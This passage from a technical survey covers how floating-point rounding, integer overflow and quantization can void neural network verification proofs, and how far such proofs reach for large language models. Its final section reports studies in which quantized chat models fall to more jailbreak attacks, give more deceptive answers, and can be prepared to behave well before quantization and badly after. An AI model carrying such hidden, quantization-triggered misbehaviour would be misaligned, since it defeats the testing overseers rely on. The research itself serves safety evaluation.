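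### Why floating-point sums depend on order and precision

Floating-point numbers have 11 significant binary digits in half precision, 24 in single and 53 in double. After each operation, the device rounds the result to a number it can represent. Single-precision numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. The expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double. In the order 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, it is 1 in both.

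In half precision, the same thing happens at 2^11, so a running total that reaches 2,048 stays there no matter how many ones the device adds. Many accelerators reduce this error by adding 16-bit products in 32-bit precision.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme sums, but almost all of them have smaller rounding errors. Developers seldom control the order of addition. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. Szász and colleagues list hardware, memory size, software libraries and batch size (the number of inputs processed together) among the factors that can change the order. It may also vary from run to run.

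### The first refuted proofs

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results on real software. Jia and Rinard trained robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They then ran the networks in PyTorch with five implementations of convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

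For each implementation, they found pairs of images that contradicted the verifier. The first image in each pair was a darkened natural image, and the verifier reported that every image within the permitted distance of it would get the same class. The second image was within that distance, but the implementation gave it a different class.

Such pairs are to be expected because the lowest margin in the region around an image changes continuously as the image changes. Take one image that is robust and another that the network assigns to a different class. The lowest margin is positive for the first and negative for the second, so for any positive threshold, some image between them has a lowest margin that is positive but below the threshold. For that image the mathematical claim is true, but rounding can decide the device's answer. Jia and Rinard also saw the noise directly. When they changed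 one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.

The darkened images sit extremely close to the point where the verifier's answer changes, so this experiment gives little information about ordinary test images. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested ordinary images, using three image classifiers running in single precision and a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. Among images with ordinary 8-bit pixels, his search found no counterexample to any certificate at the standard radii. But when he let an adversary choose the weights, the same search refuted certificates for 24, 204 and 370 test images on three networks that had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true counts may be higher.

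The practical risk seems small for naturally trained networks in single precision, but a proof in real arithmetic gives no way to distinguish such a network from a manipulated one.

Jia and Rinard suggest either modelling the floating-point details or using quantized networks, which they say eliminate the problem. This is true for integer-only execution, but some of the problem remains if the network rescales in floating point, and nearly all of it remains if the network multiplies in 16 bits.

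### Interval bounds with a known or unknown order

Interval propagation can be sound for the device if the verifier uses the device's precision, adds the terms in the same order, and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. Suppose two partial sums on the device lie inside the verifier's intervals for them. Their exact sum then lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the device's rounded result lies inside the verifier's next interval. The same argument applies at each later step.

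It fails if the verifier and the device use different orders, as a sum of three numbers in single precision shows:

| Order | Device's result | Interval computed in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 2^24 | [2^24, 2^24 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | [2^24 + 2, 2^24 + 2] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^24 + 2. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the device in the first, the device's result lies outside the verifier's interval. The car-parts supplier Continental (2026) gives a double-precision version of this example.

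Szász and colleagues prove that if the device may add terms in any order, then for some order and some input, interval propagation misses a possible result. Safe bounds would require the orders that produce the smallest and largest results, which they suspect are NP-hard to find. Sorting the terms in decreasing order, by value or by magnitude, does not always give the smallest result. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same problem, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic, with at most slightly wider intervals.

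They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. For one network, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on a graphics processor raised test accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Every verifier was unsound on at least two of the networks, because it certified images that the network would misclassify when computed at a different precision or in a different order.

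The failures show that a certificate from any of these tools is not enough to trust a network from an unknown source. They don't show how often ordinary networks are affected, because Szász and colleagues designed the failing networks to expose the gap. Ordinary models can vary too, as Blagojevich and Sunderland found when they restarted their server.

None of this rules out certification in principle. A theorem of Hwang and Lee (2025) implies that provably robust floating-point networks exist. Continental has also announced two verifiers for sums whose order can vary, one based on intervals and one on symbolic bounds.

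### Fixed-point code with a proved error bound

One way to avoid these problems is to use fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is an integer with a scale chosen in advance, usually a power of two. Its integer bits limit how large it can be, and its fractional bits limit the rounding error. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as promising because its rounding error has a known bound.

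*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that chooses the fixed-point formats automatically. The tool takes a trained network, a range for each input and a permitted output error. It uses mixed-integer linear programming to search for the most efficient combination of formats that rules out overflow and keeps the output within the permitted error of the original network's output.

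In one example, Lohar and colleagues permit an error of 0.001. To see what this requires in the six-weight network, suppose the device rounds each neuron's value once, to f fractional bits, and ignore the rounding of the weights. Each rounding moves a value by at most 2^−(f+1). The errors in h1 and h2 reach the margin through weights of size 1.1 and 0.7, and the output adds a rounding error of its own. The total error is therefore at most

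(1.1 + 0.7 + 1) · 2^−(f+1)

This is 0.0014 for 10 bits and 0.0007 for 11, so a single format for all neurons would need 11 bits. With separate formats, h2 can use 10 bits while the others use 11, for a total of 0.00085.

The tool's benchmarks are small feed-forward networks used as controllers in systems such as drones and adaptive cruise control. It found implementations for considerably more of them than an earlier sound tool did, and in much less time. The guarantee assumes that inputs stay in their stated ranges and that the compiler translates the code correctly. As with any error bound, someone still has to prove that the original controller is safe by a margin of at least 0.001.

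### Making sure that integer sums fit

Integer arithmetic can depart from the mathematical model through overflow. The device keeps each running sum in an accumulator, a register with a fixed number of bits. An 8-bit signed accumulator, for example, holds −128 to 127. Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues (2025), in *SIRA*, use interval arithmetic to compute the range [l, u] of every integer sum in a quantized network. The number of bits needed for the final value is

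P = ⌈log2(max(|l|, |u| + 1))⌉ + 1

where the brackets round up. In the integer version of the six-weight network, the sum inside h1 lies in [88, 136] and needs 9 bits, and the sum inside h2 lies in [21, 75] and needs 8. A bound based only on the formats, 6 bits for inputs and 4 for weights, would require 12.

A partial sum may still overflow. With q1 = 29 and q2 = 19, the sum inside h2 is 7 · 19 − 2 · 29 = 133 − 58 = 75. If an 8-bit accumulator wraps around, 133 becomes −123, and subtracting 58 wraps it again to the correct 75. If the accumulator instead stops at its largest value, the result is 127 − 58 = 69, and h2 comes out as 8 instead of 9. A proof must either assume wraparound or require enough bits for every partial sum.

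Umuroglu and colleagues use the method to save circuitry on reconfigurable chips, where a designer can choose the width of every accumulator. They applied it to four image classifiers, from a digit network with 59,000 parameters to a MobileNet with 4.2 million, and made accumulators 22% narrower on average. Interval arithmetic works at this size because choosing accumulator widths doesn't require tight bounds. A range twice as wide as necessary adds one bit to an accumulator, but it could easily prevent a robustness proof.

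The same analysis can eliminate floating-point rescaling. Scaling, adding a bias, applying ReLU and rounding together form a step function of the integer sum. If this function never decreases, the device can store the integer thresholds at which it increases and count how many of them the sum has reached. For h1 in the example, the thresholds are 96, 104, 112, 120, 128 and 136, and the count starts from 11, which gives exactly the same values as dividing by 8 and rounding down. An output of n bits can need 2^n − 1 thresholds per channel, so the method suits activations with very few bits.

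Storing the scales in fixed point takes fewer resources for wider activations, but it changes the network, so a proof that uses the original scales would not cover the converted version. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 69.95% to 68.46% in this conversion.

The integer analysis requires constant scales, and all products in a sum must have the same scale. The group-wise scales common in language models break the second condition. Umuroglu and colleagues also merge several floating-point scales into one and warn that this can introduce numerical errors. They checked their implementation by comparing its ranges with values recorded on real data, which can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out.

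### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers can analyse the code that the device runs instead of a mathematical description of the network. A developer translates the network into C and writes the property as an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The verifier searches for an input that violates the assertion, using the rounding rules of the C code. For quantized networks, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) describes replacing all the floating-point operations with fixed-point models before this check.

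Matching the proof to the deployed arithmetic can reveal errors that a proof over the real numbers would miss. The SoftSign activation function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a benchmark of 912 C programs, which range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

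Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they answered 11% of cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported errors in 121 programs that had none. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring faulty programs safe, which it did ten times. ESBMC solved 162 cases and made no mistakes, but it often reached no verdict even on small networks. In one category, where the networks had two hidden layers of 4 to 24 neurons, it solved 16 of 108 cases, most of them with only four neurons per layer.

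Networks from the main neural network verification competition were harder still. Of 296 cases with small control networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 cases but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

Translating the competition networks into C also gave limited evidence of how much the arithmetic matters. Other verifiers had found counterexamples in 208 cases, and all but two still violated the property in C. Counterexamples can violate a property by a wide margin, so this doesn't show that proofs transfer equally well.

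A successful proof covers one C implementation, compiled so that its operations keep their order and precision. It does not cover a library that runs the same network on a graphics processor, because that library is a different program.

### Certificates that allow for any order

Murray's method avoids the need to know the order by bounding the rounding error for all orders at once. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance ε changes the margin by at most L · ε in exact arithmetic. An ordinary certificate requires the margin at x to be greater than L · ε. Murray subtracts two more terms:

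computed margin at x − L · ε − E_x − E_region > 0

E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin that the device computes at x, and E_region does the same for every other input within ε. The exact margin at x is therefore at most E_x below the computed one. At any other input within ε, the exact margin is at most L · ε below the exact margin at x, and the computed margin is at most E_region below the exact one there. If the computed margin at x exceeds E_x + L · ε + E_region, the device chooses the same class for all these inputs.

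A classical result supplies the rounding errors. For a sum of n products, the error is at most γ times the sum of their absolute values, where

γ = (1 + u)^n − 1

and u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−11 in half precision. (Extremely small numbers need a tiny extra term.) This holds for every order of addition. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values add up to about 2^25 and γ is about 3 · 2^−24, so the error is at most about 6. The possible results, 0 and 1, are well within 6 of the exact value.

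The method carries the error forward layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the incoming error by roughly the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches a vector, and it adds its own rounding error. Since the formula for γ assumes that nothing overflows, the method also checks that every sum stays below the largest number in the format.

Murray tested this on six fully connected ReLU classifiers in single precision. In the results below, EMNIST contains handwritten characters and HIGGS contains particle physics data. The last column uses an additional double-precision run to measure some of the rounding errors instead of assuming worst-case values for them.

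| Data | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, while the ordinary certificate's requirement grows with ε. The inputs are about 200 times as large as ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. That EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses little more than one percentage point, so network size does not explain the exception.

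Nothing passes in half precision. For 784 inputs, γ is about 0.47, so the bound allows an error of nearly half the sum of the absolute products. In single precision, γ is 0.00005. The bounds become useless once n · u reaches 1, which happens at 2,048 inputs in half precision and at 256 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits. For weight-only quantization, the method could certify a network whose weights the device converts to single precision, but not one that computes in 16 bits throughout. Murray leaves 16-bit products with 32-bit sums to future work.

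A proof assistant checked the mathematics but not the Python program that issues the certificates. The method also assumes that the device rounds each operation separately in the standard way. It does not cover fused operations, special kernels (the low-level routines that carry out a layer) or reduced-precision accelerators.

Researchers disagree about whether older tools already offered this kind of guarantee. Murray counts DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues made both give wrong results by changing the order of operations and the precision. For a deployed model, these counterexamples matter more than the guarantee the tools were meant to provide. Even a verifier that accounts for rounding correctly may prove little. In Murray's comparison, the single-precision mode of GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, proved almost nothing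 on four of the five image networks.

### Deployment changes that void a proof

A claim has to specify its number format and arithmetic, and the deployed model has to use the same ones. Some engineering changes that look routine break this condition.

Many systems compute each activation scale at run time from the largest value in the current input, so the rounding step varies between inputs. A proof that assumes fixed scales does not cover these systems. Letting the scales range over intervals makes the bounds very wide, which is why Umuroglu and colleagues exclude run-time scales. If the system computes one scale for a whole batch, the result for one input can also depend on the other inputs in the batch.

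Fusing operations can void a proof by making the calculation more precise. A fused kernel combines several steps and may skip the rounding between them. In the integer version of the six-weight network, the proved lower bound on the margin is 45. At q1 = 29 and q2 = 19, the sum inside h2 is 75, which becomes 9 after division by 8 and rounding down. If a fused kernel uses 9.375 instead, the margin is 9 · 11 − 6 · 9.375 = 42.75, below the proved bound. The decision is still correct here, but the same difference could change it if the proved bound were close to zero.

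A different kernel or chip can change the order of additions, the width of the accumulator, or what happens on overflow. The order doesn't affect integer sums that don't overflow, and Murray's certificates allow for any order in single precision, but most other floating-point proofs don't. Jia and Rinard had to search for counterexamples separately for each convolution routine because each had its own pattern of errors. A software update or a larger batch can change which routine runs without changing the model file. Some software, such as TensorFlow in single precision, also replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which requires different constants in Murray's error bounds.

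Preprocessing happens before the network receives its input, so the proof usually doesn't cover it. Suppose a certificate covers changes of up to one grey level around a stored test image. If a new image decoder or resizing filter changes some pixels by two levels, the network receives an input outside the certified region, even though the photograph is the same. Even dividing pixel values by 256 instead of 255, a difference that QEBVerif includes in its bounds, shifts a white pixel by almost one grey level, which is nearly the whole certified radius.

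## What can be bounded for large language models

None of the proofs described so far covers a large language model. For models of this size, researchers have proved limits on the output error of one layer at a time. They still have to test whether a quantized model refuses dangerous requests.

### How large models are rounded

Developers usually give each small group of weights its own scale, then either round every weight to the nearest grid point or use GPTQ, also called OPTQ. After rounding each weight, GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded so that the neuron's output on calibration data changes as little as possible. The calibration data are sample texts that the developer runs through the model to record each layer's input activations.

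Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, the quantization step is 1, and both inputs always have the same value x in the calibration data. The original output is 0.8x. Rounding to nearest turns both weights into 0, so the output is 0 and the error is 0.8x. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1. The output is then x, which reduces the error to 0.2x.

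The second weight has moved by 0.6, more than half a step, so the half-step weight box does not contain this neuron. Larger moves are possible. In practice GPTQ adds a penalty of λ times the squared change in the weights, and λ is commonly set to 1% of the squared activations, summed over the calibration tokens and averaged over the layer's inputs. With this λ, a bound in *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a root-mean-square move of about five steps per weight, so a single weight in a neuron with 4,096 inputs could move by about 320 steps. Zhang and colleagues construct cases where one weight's move grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as the bound permits, but they expect much smaller moves in most practical cases.

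### Bounds for one layer

*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) states the first two bounds in the table. Zhang and colleagues prove the next three, including those for Qronos, a newer relative of GPTQ. The last two come from *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization* (George and Saab, 2026). "Random rounding" means rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result equal the original value.

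| Method | What the bound limits | Inputs it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Average squared error of a layer's output | Any distribution with known correlations | Certain |
| GPTQ with random rounding and limited corrections | The same | The same | Chosen in advance, such as 99% |
| GPTQ, unlimited grid | Total squared error of one neuron's output | Calibration data | Certain |
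| GPTQ with random rounding, unlimited grid | Largest single error in a layer's output | Calibration data | Chosen in advance |
| Qronos, unlimited grid | As for GPTQ, including error from earlier layers | Calibration data | Certain, or chosen in advance with random rounding |
| GPTQ, unlimited grid | Average squared error of one neuron's output | New data from the same distribution | Chosen in advance, over the draw of calibration data |
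| GPTQ with random rounding, unlimited grid | The same | New data from any distribution | On average over the rounding, or chosen in advance |

An example layer shows how tight these bounds are. It has 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs, and weights with a maximum of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.025. If the activations have an average square of 1, a typical output is about 1.6. At 4 bits with one scale for the layer, half a quantization step is 0.1/15 = 0.0067.

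For round-to-nearest, the average squared error of one output is at most

N · (s/2)² · v

where N is the number of inputs, s is the step, and v is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of activations. If the inputs are uncorrelated, v is 1 and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.43. If all inputs are always equal, v is 4,096 and the limit rises to 27, because all the rounding errors can then add up.

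For GPTQ on calibration data, the average squared activation replaces v, apart from a small term for λ. The limit is then 0.43 in both cases. GPTQ does better on correlated inputs because only the part of a rounding error's effect that the remaining inputs can't reproduce adds to the total error. In the two-weight example, the second input can fully reproduce the effect of the first rounding, so that rounding adds no error and the whole error comes from rounding 0.8 to 1. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) gives a tight version of this bound that allows a different scale for each weight, so it also covers groups.

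These GPTQ bounds assume an infinite grid, but a 4-bit grid has only 16 values. GPTQ's corrections can push a weight far outside the grid's range, and clipping it back can cause a large error. The version that Gadhikar and colleagues analyse limits the corrections so that, with high probability, every weight stays within the range. With 99% probability, its error in the example layer is at most 1.6, about as large as a typical output. This bound is almost four times the round-to-nearest limit for uncorrelated inputs, but one-seventeenth of the limit for equal inputs. It does not apply to the ordinary GPTQ that developers run.

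The average error can also be small while the error at one token is large. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a single calibration sample accounts for the entire error. Their bound for random rounding limits the error in every output on every calibration token, but it is loose and grows with the number of tokens. For 2,048 tokens and 99% probability, it allows errors of about 7 in the example layer, more than four times a typical output.

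Each layer also receives inputs that earlier quantized layers have changed. GPTQ does not correct this inherited error, so all of it adds to the bound. Qronos adjusts the layer's weights to cancel part of the error, and its bound includes only the remainder.

### From calibration data to new text

GPTQ does well on the two-weight neuron's calibration data because the two inputs are always equal there. When the first input is 0 and the second is 1, the original neuron outputs 0.4 and the GPTQ version outputs 1. GPTQ's error is then 0.6, compared with 0.4 for rounding to nearest.

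George and Saab show how λ limits this kind of overfitting. With probability 1 − ε over the choice of calibration data, the expected squared error on a new input from the same distribution is at most

1 / (1 − √(t/λ)) · (C + λD) / m, with t = 2R² ln(N/ε)

Here C is the total squared error on the m calibration tokens, D is the squared change in the weights, and R is the greatest possible length of an activation vector. The bound requires λ > t.

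The usual λ is far too small for this theorem. In the example layer, R² is at least 4,096, so 99% probability requires a t of at least 106,000. The usual λ here is 1% of the number of calibration tokens, so reaching t would take more than ten million tokens. A developer could raise λ instead, but a very large λ turns GPTQ back into round-to-nearest. The theorem also assumes independent samples, while neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other.

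Their other result holds for any distribution of new inputs and any calibration data, but it requires random rounding. For new inputs of the same average size, it limits the root-mean-square error in the example layer to 4.3 with the usual λ, and to 0.6 with a λ 100 times larger. George and Saab tested choices of λ only on small synthetic datasets, where the usual choices gave large errors when there were few calibration samples.

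Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, found that gains on one text can fail to carry over to others in real models too. Guo compared two rules for setting how strongly each part of a 4-bit model should correct inherited error. The whole-model rule used the model's loss on 4,096 tokens, while the local rule used only the error in the part's own output. On Llama-3-8B, the whole-model rule's loss was 0.021 per token lower than the local rule's on those tokens, but 0.008 higher on other text from the same source and 0.075 higher on a novel. On Qwen3-8B, however, the whole-model rule still had the lower loss on new text.

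### Why the layer bounds do not add up

Reducing the error in each layer doesn't always reduce the error of the whole network, because errors from different layers can cancel. Guo used a two-layer network with one weight per layer to refute a published guarantee that correcting the error inherited from earlier layers never makes the final output worse. If the inherited error is −0.10 and the new rounding error is +0.11, the output is off by 0.01, but removing the inherited error leaves it off by 0.11.

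If a proof ignores cancellation, its error bound must grow at the worst possible rate. In the example layer, the absolute weights into one neuron add up to about 4,096 × 0.02 = 82, so interval arithmetic multiplies an incoming error bound by 82. The signal grows by a factor of only 1.6, so the interval grows 51-fold relative to the signal. Bounding the Euclidean length of the error vector is less pessimistic. Such a random matrix stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 3.2, which is twice the growth of the signal, while a typical error grows at the same rate as the signal.

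| Matrices in a row | Relative growth, intervals | Relative growth, Euclidean length | Relative growth, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 350 million | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 10^17 | 1,024 | 1 |

A transformer with 32 blocks and four matrices per block, all applied in sequence, has 128 matrices in a row, and even the Euclidean bound would grow by a factor of about 10^38 across them. This calculation leaves out the new rounding errors in each layer, the nonlinear functions, and the shortcuts that carry activations past a layer unchanged, so it shows only how fast worst-case bounds can grow.

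Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, makes the bounds looser still. It multiplies a query vector for one token by a key vector for another to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights for an average. Both vectors contain errors. If each has 128 entries of size 1 with errors of up to 0.1, the score can be off by 2.4 after the model divides it by √128. If one score rises by 2.4 and another falls by 2.4, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of more than 100. The vectors being averaged also contain errors, so the average multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain vectors.

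Normalization divides each activation by a measure of the vector's size. This keeps the activations from growing without limit, but it brings back the dependency problem, because the activation and the divisor depend on the same values. For an activation in [0.9, 1.1] and a size in [0.5, 1.5], interval arithmetic gives a quotient in [0.6, 2.2].

Verifiers can bound the products in attention above and below by planes and carry linear bounds through the model. But *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage, and its method covers changes to the input, with the weights fixed.

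Text generation adds a further difficulty because each token the model outputs becomes part of its next input. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the condition from the 2e argument has to hold at every step. If quantization changes 0.5% of choices, independently of each other, a 200-token answer has only a 37% chance of staying the same. After the first changed token, the two models have different inputs, so a bound that assumes equal inputs no longer applies. If the model samples its tokens, a proof also has to bound their probabilities.

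No published certificate appears to cover a complete transformer of any size under weight rounding. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) comes closest, combining quantization errors from attention and the other parts of a transformer into a theoretical bound on the error in the final output. Applying this bound to a trained model would require proven limits on the size of the model's activations and on how much each part can amplify an error. Zhang and colleagues expect their layer bounds to extend to transformers but leave this to future work. They call guarantees for perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, an open problem. The largest network on which QEBVerif proved any error bounds had about four million parameters, some 2,000 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model.

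### Do refusals survive quantization?

Tests have produced mixed results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked two smaller chat models by varying how the models sample their answers. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-4B unsafe and deceptive requests and had another language model judge its answers. Several of the tests use AWQ, a method that protects the most influential weights by rescaling them before rounding.

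| Model | Format | What the test counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 8-bit floating point | Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| Beam | 4-bit floating point | Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AWQ, 4 bits | Successful attacks | 29.8% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | AWQ, 4 bits | Successful attacks | 9.4% | 17.9% |
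| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit integers | Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit integers | Deceptive answers | 42.7% | 53.7% |

The Qwen tests used 300 requests each. If the samples are treated as independent, the rise in unsafe answers from 14.7% to 19.0% could be due to chance, but the rise in deceptive answers probably isn't. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Agnihotri and colleagues found a much larger increase in unsafe answers after quantization to 4-bit integers, from 56.7% to 77.6%. However, 42% of the quantized model's answers were so repetitive that they counted as incoherent, so part of the increase may reflect general damage to the model rather than a greater tendency to comply with requests.

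Ordinary quality tests can miss a large drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard quality score fell by less than 2 points or rose. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

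The number of bits doesn't explain these losses. At 4 bits, refusals, as counted by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models with GGUF, a format common on personal computers, but by as much as 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, likewise found that no single method was best for safety at 4 bits. Beam's stable results might come from its size, its number format or the way Reflection AI quantized it, and the existing tests don't separate these causes.

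The data used during quantization can matter more than the rounding. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with AQLM, a method that also fine-tunes the model. The share of attacks that succeeded was 18.5% when they used ten harmless examples and 77.4% when they used ten harmful ones. Someone can also prepare a model to behave well before quantization and badly afterwards, so tests of the original model can't establish how the quantized one will behave.

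A refusal rate, like test accuracy, can stay steady while individual answers change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracked individual answers to 320 harmful requests. It quantized the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens, not the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had refused before. New refusals of other requests offset most of that change. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but the model complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused. Beam's nearly constant averages could hide similar changes.
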